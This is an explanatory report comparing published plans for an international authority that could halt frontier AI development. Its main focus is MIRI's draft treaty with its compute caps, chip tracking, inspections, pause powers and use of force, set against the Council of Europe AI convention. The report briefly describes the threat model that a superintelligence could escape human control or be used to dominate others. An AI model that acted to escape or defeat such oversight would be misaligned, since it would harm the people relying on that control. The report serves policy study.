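# International AI agreements and the powers that plans for a global AI authority require

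## What an exit from AI danger means and how states bind themselves

International AI agreements are texts that governments adopt together about developing and using artificial intelligence. Such texts are called instruments, whether or not they are binding. By December 2026 they included a Council of Europe treaty, declarations from a series of AI summits, and the UN General Assembly resolution that created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025. None of them gives an international body the power to stop a company or government from training an AI model.

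Some researchers think the world needs an international body with the power to halt AI development anywhere. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban the largest training runs and let a technical body pause smaller ones. Several other published plans would also give an international authority the power to halt development.

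Governments disagree about whether to move in that direction. In the week the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration calling for humans to keep control of AI, while President Trump dismissed the idea of any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026) recounts both events in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Whether such a declaration is enough depends on how much its legal form obliges its supporters to do, and on what one thinks the danger is and how it ends.

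### The end of the dangerous period

An exit from AI danger means that humanity has safely reached the end of the period in which advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. One philosophical source of the idea is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally within their borders, and no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether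 the hypothesis is true.

On this account, a vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability arrives and closes when affordable protection arrives or people lose the capability again. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and only changed institutions can prevent the catastrophe.

For AI, this allows two quite different endings. Researchers might learn to build superintelligence that people can control, or defences that work against its misuse. Alternatively, a ban might hold indefinitely. The research group Convergence Analysis accepts either as "existential security", a state in which the risk stays negligible forever or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. It says the expected time before the arrangement fails should be several hundreds or thousands of years. A twenty-year halt would not meet that standard, but it would give researchers time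 for the technical work. Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), describe a halt in those terms in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want a worldwide halt, potentially lasting decades, until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume, and they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses "exit" more narrowly, to mean the relaxation or end of an agreement, which can come while the danger persists. Finke looked at how a set of arms-control and environmental treaties end and found that none specifies conditions under which it lapses because it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly regulate early withdrawal by individual states. Drafters of an AI halt would therefore have little precedent for specifying who decides that development may resume, and on what evidence.

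### Why some authors look beyond companies and single states

If only one company stops training larger models, it loses ground to its competitors, and the danger from their work remains. In an open letter of September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

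National law reaches every company in a country, but the same problem then arises between countries. Barnett and Scher think a halt in the United States alone might be the easiest first step, and that the sacrifice would signal to other governments that it is serious. They do not expect such a halt to last, because other countries would keep advancing and could eventually build the dangerous systems. A domestic halt is therefore more valuable when the country has a longer lead, because the lead is the time it has to negotiate a wider halt. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months, which would give Washington about that long to negotiate before it lost first place.

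MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes this as a coordination problem, because nobody gains from a machine that escapes human control, yet AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formalizes the problem with a game-theoretic model. Each state weighs the harm from a catastrophe against the harm from letting its rival get ahead, and above some level of risk, pausing becomes its best response. In some conditions both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will keep racing despite the risk and win. An agreement that each side can verify would remove that fear, so even purely self-interested states could have reason to sign one if they rate the risk high enough. The model uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and a government that thinks the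 true figure is close to zero has no reason to pause.

Many people think it is low, or that the danger lies elsewhere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts expert views into three groups and gives an example of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superintelligence to escape control and cause human extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects whoever builds it first to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects neither. The groups partly overlap, since many who expect dominance also assign a significant probability to catastrophe.

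Others agree that AI is dangerous but reject the remedy. Aschenbrenner's view leads to a US government project that would win the race and then set the rules. Under another proposal, great powers would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, because he worries that a power that fears subjugation may start a preventive war. Supporters of "defensive acceleration" want to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones.

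An authority strong enough to halt AI everywhere could also be turned to authoritarian ends. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this and rate the halt they propose as a medium risk for locking in a bad political order, but they argue that a multilateral design carries less of that risk than one country's dominance would. These ratings rest on their judgement rather than on measurement, and someone who fears world government more than AI could reasonably reverse them.

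### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Most of the plans would control AI through the hardware that produces it. In a training run, many specialized chips adjust a model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months, until the model performs well on its training data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a run is a rough measure of the model's scale. A compute cap is a legal limit on that total. MIRI would require monitoring above 10²² FLOP and prohibit any training above 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the proposed cap.

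The draft counts hardware in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and would move any cluster larger than 16 of these into monitored facilities. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000. The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 16 chips take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and roughly five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore break the reporting rule within a month, but could not easily break the ban.

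Chips suit this purpose because large numbers of them are hard to hide and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computation. Finke points out that a compute cap would therefore not pause AI progress, even if governments set it below the scale that developers commonly use. A fixed cap slowly stops working, so the plans call for a body that can lower it without a new treaty.

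### What each legal form can compel

States ordinarily bind themselves by treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text. A state that signs it subject to ratification has not yet agreed to be bound, but Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state formally consents when it ratifies. The interval between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and for many treaties it lasts years. A treaty usually enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented, and it then binds only those states. They cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it.

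Two default rules in the Vienna Convention would limit an AI halt. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, so a ban would leave non-members free to train any AI system. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a member that declines it. Negotiators can write a different amendment rule into the treaty, which the compute caps just described would need, but they cannot remove the need for outsiders' consent.

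A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or to later agreements, usually called protocols. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the ozone agreements as its example. A 1985 convention stated the aims, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added specific obligations. A framework convention binds its members, but a general duty to manage risks requires them to do very little until somebody specifies what that duty involves. States must also consent to each protocol separately.

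Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter let the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, discuss almost anything and recommend measures to states. The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies and approve the UN's budget. A resolution can therefore set up and fund an expert panel, but it cannot oblige any country to let the panel's members into a laboratory.

Only the Security Council can impose new duties on nearly every state at once. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council may determine that a situation threatens the peace and then order measures such as cutting off trade and communications, or authorize force if those prove inadequate. Article 25 requires all UN members to carry out its decisions, and the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not block these enforcement measures. In principle, the Council could declare a training run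 a threat to the peace and require the host country to stop it. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Two of these members, the United States and China, are the leading developers of AI, and either could veto an order against itself.

Summit declarations are among the weaker forms of commitment between states. According to the United Nations guide, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, not creating binding obligations. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended. A government that ignores a non-binding declaration risks embarrassment, but other governments have no legal claim against it.

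### Assessing, monitoring, verifying and enforcing

Even a binding duty leaves open how anyone would discover a breach and what would follow. Discussions of AI governance often confuse four jobs: assessing evidence, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Restaurant food safety illustrates the differences. Scientists assess evidence when they study food poisoning and work out how cold a refrigerator has to be. The local authority monitors a kitchen by having the cook record the refrigerator's temperature every morning and send in the log. An inspector verifies the log by arriving unannounced and checking it against a separate thermometer. If the food is warm, the authority enforces the rule by fining the owner or closing the restaurant.

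Any of these can exist without the others. Scientists may publish findings about refrigerators that no cook reads. A log without inspections is only as reliable as the cook who keeps it, and an inspector with no power to close the kitchen can only write a report. For AI, assessment means reviewing research and testing models to learn what they can do. Monitoring means keeping track of training runs and chips, often through the developers' own reports. Verification means checking those reports with inspectors, instruments or intelligence. Enforcement means stopping a training run or penalizing whoever started it. MIRI assigns the four to different articles of its draft.

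They also require very different things from a government. A panel that assesses published evidence needs nothing from a state except perhaps some funding. Verification requires access to data centres that hold commercial and possibly military secrets. This is one reason Barnett and Scher treat inspectors' visits as a second, more intrusive check, used when the first monitoring raises an alarm. A state can sincerely support assessment and oppose every later step, so creating a scientific panel is weak evidence that inspection will follow.

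### Three ways to leave a power out

When an instrument lacks one of these powers, the drafts and meeting records may show why, but the final text does not. International lawyers already use such material to interpret treaties, as Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows when the wording is unclear. This report instead uses it to find out what happened to a power during the negotiation.

A power may be missing from an agreement because negotiators removed it after someone proposed it, because they discussed it and left it for later, or because no state ever formally proposed it. Removal is the best evidence of refusal. It shows that at least one participant with enough weight to change the text did not want the power there, although the objection may have been to the wording or the forum more than to the power itself. Postponement is harder to interpret, because "later" can be a real timetable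 or a polite way to say no. The usual way to tell is whether anyone set a date or gave a body the task of returning to the question.

States may not have proposed a power simply because the forum had another purpose. The lack of missile limits in a fisheries treaty is not evidence that its parties oppose such limits, and states are unlikely to propose a cap on FLOP in a human rights organization. But a power may also go unproposed because other states would refuse it, since diplomats seldom spend effort on proposals they expect to lose. Showing such a refusal requires evidence from outside the negotiations, such as a government's public rejection of the whole idea.

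## The powers that published plans give an international authority

An exit-securing plan settles who will bring humanity safely to the end of the dangerous period, and with what powers. The plans that give this task to an international authority draw on eight powers:

1. a binding ban or cap on dangerous development that covers companies, governments and militaries;
2. tracking of AI chips and control of their supply;
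3. inspection;
4. stopping a training run or closing a facility;
5. limits on dangerous research;
6. penalties for violators and outsiders, and limits on withdrawal;
7. changing technical rules without a new treaty;
8. deciding when development may resume.

The most detailed of these plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on most of them. The team believed the agreement would be enough to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but that governments lacked the will to do so.

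### Who would run the MIRI agreement

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, sets policy and the budget, and it can act only when all its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. It coordinates the tracking of chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical limits. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, and any Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

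An earlier version shared power more widely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would have set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected with geography taken into account. A majority of the council could have sent inspectors into any member state at short notice. Under the later text, the United States or China could block such an inspection on its own territory.

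According to the notes to the earlier version, governments may prefer a looser design because they don't trust a central agency or fear that its most powerful members would control it. The later draft partly makes up for the veto by having the Technical Body pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments. Their intelligence services would then judge for themselves who was cheating.

### The ban and the caps

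Article I commits members not to develop superintelligence, and not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This rule alone would lead to disputes about what a developer was trying to build, so Article II treats any unauthorized training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of intent.

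Article IV prohibits members from carrying out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or letting anyone in their territory do so. The ban covers ministries and armed forces as well as companies. If it covered only companies, a government could continue the same work in a military laboratory, and its rivals would have to assume it was doing so.

A developer who plans a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first show the Technical Body the training code and data and estimate the total computation. The run can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, approve it in writing. It may use only training methods from an approved list. Developers need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. The Technical Body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as training models for medicine or self-driving cars, even above the cap.

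A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights (the internal numbers) of many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not recall downloaded copies, but they could try to prevent people from making those models much more capable.

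The main cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is far below current practice, and a training run at the cap would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither was among the largest models that year. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and the largest runs that year took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, 500 times the cap. Many companies do not publish how much compute they use, and the gap has probably widened since.

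MIRI did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the cap below them because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires, and developers can find out what a model can do only after training it. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and better algorithms would by then produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. The team accepts that the number is a gamble. If 10²⁴ FLOP turned out to be enough for superintelligence, the agreement would allow a developer to build it.

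### Why the draft limits both clusters and runs

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that peak perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, they take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, as mentioned earlier. MIRI gives shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's speed, and achieves 50% of the peak.

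The draft needs the limit on clusters to make secret training slow, and the cap on training runs to make large-scale training illegal where inspectors can see it. If members capped runs but let clusters of any size go undeclared, a developer could finish a banned run before anyone knew the chips existed, because ten thousand H100s working at the same 40% would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. If members declared every cluster but didn't cap runs, inspectors could watch a company train a superintelligence and have no legal grounds to stop it.

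The cluster limit is less effective at preventing further training of existing models. Sixteen undeclared chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate, and in about ten weeks at MIRI's. A group with $500,000 of hardware could therefore secretly train a downloaded model past that limit. MIRI acknowledges that the Technical Body might have to lower the cluster limit, for example to eight H100-equivalents. That would double all these times but also leave inspectors with many more small clusters to find.

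### Tracking chips and inspecting sites

Under Article V, members have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. They give the Technical Body a register of these chips, with locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and must announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips stay on the register until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, since a state could otherwise report working chips as scrap. Owners keep their property, and a university that had to move a small cluster into a monitored data centre could go on using it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

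A register of existing chips would soon be out of date if factories could sell new ones freely. Article VI therefore requires monitoring of chip production, from manufacture to installation, and halts production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible. The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. The rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, but a country with its own production line could supply itself for much longer.

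To show what the chips are doing, Article VII provides for continuous checks at declared sites. These may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and repeat runs of a declared computation to see whether the results match. Members may keep foreign inspectors further away from sensitive facilities and rely more on automated monitoring there. That would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but outsiders would have the least access to some of the sites they would worry about most.

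For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits requested by another state. Members must offer whistleblowers asylum. Article X gives the host country 24 hours to open the site and allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Both sides must have accepted the inspectors. Without these inspections, the register would show only what each government had chosen to declare. It is uncertain how small a hidden cluster inspectors could find, and MIRI expects the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

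### Stopping a run or closing a facility

Article IV lets the Technical Body order a developer to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. If inspectors could only report a dangerous run, they might be too late, because a model cannot be untrained once somebody has copied it. Under Article VII, if the Technical Body cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the facility's operator must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

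Read literally, the veto in Article III also covers these orders. China could refuse to let an American training run begin. But if China's inspector approved the run and the Technical Body later ordered a pause, the United States could veto the order. The authority is therefore strongest before training starts. It is also strong against countries outside the Council, which have no veto.

### Limits on research

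A fixed cap on FLOP becomes less effective as algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a training run at the cap would match the largest runs of 2025 in under six years, even if everyone obeyed the rules. The limit on clusters would weaken too. Within three years a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start, and no inspectorate could monitor every computer with one powerful chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

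Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on methods for training across scattered clusters and on better AI chip designs and manufacturing methods. The Technical Body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest, while work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

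Under Article IX, each country assigns an agency to keep in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted research and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, check where they now work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But the wider field includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions who know the basics. A few people with ordinary computers could pursue an approach that needs little hardware, and MIRI concedes that other countries might not notice.

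It also concedes that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". It argues that computation and algorithms both drive progress, so a halt that limits only one will fail as the other advances. Someone who rejects research limits must accept either a shorter halt or a cap and cluster limit that keep falling until they reach consumer computers.

### Penalties, outsiders and withdrawal

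If the Council finds that a member has broken the rules, Article XI lets it impose more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These are measures a state may take to prevent the development of superintelligence, and under Article XII they include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI facilities.

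Before using force, a state must try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. The Council reviews each action, but a state does not need its permission to begin, so the power to use force belongs to individual governments rather than to the authority.

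The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This basis is weak because Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members could promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression. But a treaty ordinarily cannot bind a state without its consent, so a non-member could regard the strike as an act of war.

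Outsiders would face pressure long before that. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could also stop them from renting chips through the cloud. Countries that joined could keep using chips to run existing models. A small country might well prefer to join on these terms, though a large one with its own chip industry would have less to lose by staying out.

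Without limits on withdrawal, a state could import chips as a member, then leave and use them to race ahead. Article XV allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, but during that year the departing state must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. It also remains exposed to Protective Actions after it leaves. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, so the provision depends on the threat of force. MIRI mentions stronger alternatives, such as remote switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leaves them out of its text.

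### Changing the rules

As algorithms improve, the Technical Body can revise the thresholds and definitions without a new treaty, though a Council member can veto the revisions. It may test models that developers train within the limits to see whether those limits still make sense. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

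Article XIV goes further and lets the Council amend the agreement. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, whereas the Vienna Convention's default rule would let any country in the agreement decline them. India or France would therefore be accepting in advance any changes that the United States and China agreed on. This provision makes the agreement quick to adapt, but it may also be the hardest one for other countries to accept.

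### Other ways to assign the powers

Other plans use many of the same powers but give them to different bodies or use them under different conditions. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024), the plan of the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures. In its first phase, countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing AI that humans do not control. These measures are meant to be strong enough to keep superintelligence from appearing for 20 years. International institutions follow in the second phase to make the controls last. Humanity then uses the time to develop powerful AI that is safe. In an emergency, the authorities can call on a model's developer, or the provider that rents out the chips, to shut the model down.

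If national laws come before a treaty, a parliament can act without waiting for other countries to agree. However, any country that went first would risk being overtaken. MIRI's draft avoids that risk by binding the United States and China together from the start, but it would do nothing until both were willing.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would pause development only under certain conditions. It gives the main role to AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. Above the threshold, a developer would have to let the institutes examine the model's inner workings at intervals during training, and would also undergo audits of its security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned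 would have to make sure that development paused.

The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Chip sellers would report their sales, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers. An international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each state would be responsible for enforcement. The proposal includes no limits on research, no sanctions and no terms for withdrawal. Scholefield and colleagues place more hope in incentives, especially trade and a share in the benefits of AI.

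Such a treaty works only if the institutes can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and they cite the British institute's own statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Most doubtful cases will therefore go ahead if regulators must show that a model is dangerous, but stop if developers must show that it is safe.

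The proposed treaty says that the institutes should be convinced, and lets them demand a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. That standard would change little if the institutes applied it loosely, but a strict application could produce something close to MIRI's halt, because developers cannot yet explain how their models reach their conclusions. The institutes would examine a model during its training, whereas MIRI wants to prevent any large model from reaching that stage.

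Proposals for a joint laboratory assume that the world could keep developing advanced AI if nobody had to race. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) sorts AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop or run very high-risk AI. Extreme-risk AI would stay banned until sufficient safety measures were in place. The plan suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a way of settling disputes.

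Other versions set their limits in FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher limit is a twentieth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, so even the laboratory would work with smaller models than companies had already trained. *A Narrow Path* also includes a joint project, called GUARD.

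*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes giving most of the world's frontier computing power to an international organization, the IOCCR, which would keep it in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. The IOCCR could stop dangerous work by refusing access to the chips. Because whoever controlled the facilities might otherwise dominate everyone else, states would keep ways to stop the IOCCR, ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single country in extreme cases.

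A joint laboratory would attract researchers, give states a reason to join and let safety work continue on advanced models. It would not by itself make those models safe. MIRI objects that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, or make it reliably pursue what people want. Scholefield, Martin and Barten likewise refuse to exempt an international laboratory from their threshold.

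All these plans include a legal limit on dangerous development and a way to stop it, and nearly all regulate developers through chips or the companies that rent them out. The plans differ much more on where to set the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP with a yearly review in Geneva, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but only to decide which models pose a systemic risk. The plans differ most on restricting research, using force, and letting anyone keep building while the danger lasts.

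### Whether the MIRI draft contains an exit

The plans also differ over how the restrictions end. The main alternative to MIRI's draft on this point is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about the plan, describes it as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each can take time to become confident in its systems without fearing that the other will cut corners.

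Some supporters of Plan A object that MIRI's draft would impose a halt with no good way to end it. They believe that AI systems more capable than today's, but still weak enough to control, could greatly speed up safety research. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to build such systems, and its research limits would probably also slow some safety work. These critics also doubt that a halt could last for decades, because governments change, countries may pull out, and such regimes often break down in war games.

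Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a governing body that can change the rules. That body could raise the cap once researchers had produced convincing evidence of safety. Before then, it could grant a safety team more computation for a particular experiment. They argue that detailed conditions written today would be guesses about matters that later officials will understand better. The critics answer that a body that starts approving more capable models one step at a time has in effect adopted Plan A.

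The articles do give the Council this power. It can amend the agreement and approve higher thresholds, and the Technical Body can exempt safety evaluations from the cap. MIRI also suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years;
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
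- a globally monitored project that would proceed with due caution.

But these conditions appear in the discussion around the draft, not in its articles. The articles specify who decides but not what would count as enough evidence. They also make the halt easier to continue than to end. The Council can loosen restrictions only if both the United States and China agree, so either country could prolong them indefinitely. The Director-General's emergency power applies when inaction poses a security risk, which is a much better reason to lower a cap than to raise it. The only regular chance to reconsider the whole agreement is a review conference every three years.

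The two sides disagree about whether people can control an AI capable enough to do serious safety research, so a clearer clause on resumption would not settle the dispute. MIRI calls reliance on such systems an irresponsible gamble, because early ones may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones would be harder to trust. If MIRI is right, a long halt with weaker models loses little. But if people can control such systems, MIRI's restrictions would delay the discoveries that could justify lifting them.

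Other plans provide more directly for AI development to resume. Under the conditional treaty, the safety institutes decide about one model at a time, so there need not be a general halt that would later have to be lifted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a ban on extreme-risk AI that would end when safety measures are sufficient. A council could make the political decision to end it, and a commission could advise the council. The table compares these arrangements with MIRI's and groups together the plans that include a joint laboratory.

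| Power | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Plans with a joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban or cap | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP by companies, governments or militaries | No fixed ban; audits above a threshold, ideally for military models too | No superintelligence for 20 years (*A Narrow Path*); ban on extreme-risk AI (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) |
| 2. Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites; control of production and sales | Reports from chip sellers and cloud companies | IOCCR holds most frontier computing power |
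| 3. Inspection | Inspectors at declared sites; challenge inspections if the Council agrees | Routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international institution | States and the IOCCR both monitor chips |
| 4. Stopping | Pause orders; operators switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify | States pause models that the institutes find too risky | Emergency shutdown by developers or compute providers (*A Narrow Path*); IOCCR refuses access to chips |
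| 5. Research | Bans on some research, monitoring of the rest | None | Very high-risk AI only inside the laboratory (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) |
| 6. Penalties and withdrawal | Sanctions, then force; a departing state gives up its large clusters | No sanctions or withdrawal terms; trade and shared benefits as incentives | Collective off-switches; intervention by one state in extreme cases (IOCCR plan) |
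| 7. Changing rules | Technical Body, subject to veto; emergency changes for 30 days | Institutes revise the threshold | Thresholds change over time (IOCCR plan) |
| 8. Resumption | Council by consensus, with no fixed test | Institutes decide model by model | When safety measures are sufficient (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) |

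## The Council of Europe convention, 2022 to 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. It has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on the treaty in 2022. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks. China did not take part. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and in September the Council of Europe (2024) opened the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in Vilnius.

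The convention contains no rules about superintelligence, training compute or chips. The dangers listed in its preamble include discrimination, unlawful surveillance and censorship. Article 3, which defines the convention's scope, largely prevents its general duties from covering the training of advanced models. Such coverage would matter to a plan for halting AI, because the convention's members would then have accepted some international obligation about the activity to be controlled.

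### Governments, companies and security services

Each party (a state, or the EU, that has consented to be bound) must apply the convention to the AI activities of its public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. These activities range from planning and data collection to retiring the system.

For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration and may change it at any time. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the duty to address risks is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and a party may use voluntary measures, but merely acknowledging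 the risks is not enough. A government could plausibly argue that a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies meets this standard. Another party could disagree, because the explanatory report is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation of it.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. A private laboratory working for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The exemption depends on the activity's purpose, so if a company sells the same model to an intelligence agency and to hospitals, the convention still covers the hospitals' use. It also covers police work that does not involve national security.

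The convention entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organization's work.

### Whether the convention covers training

The plans would control a powerful model while a developer is training it, before anyone else can use it. Article 3(3) of the convention excludes most research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. The exclusion does not apply if "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On the natural reading, if a company spends three months training a model in its own data centre, and nobody outside the company uses the model or takes part in a test, the convention does not apply during those months, however many FLOP the company uses.

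The exception for testing would probably apply if the company tried out the model on real job applicants or let it act on other people's computer systems. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might argue that training itself is an activity "similar" to testing, because it endangers the right to life. But the drafters exempted research in general and made risky testing the exception, and little of the exemption would remain if training counted as testing.

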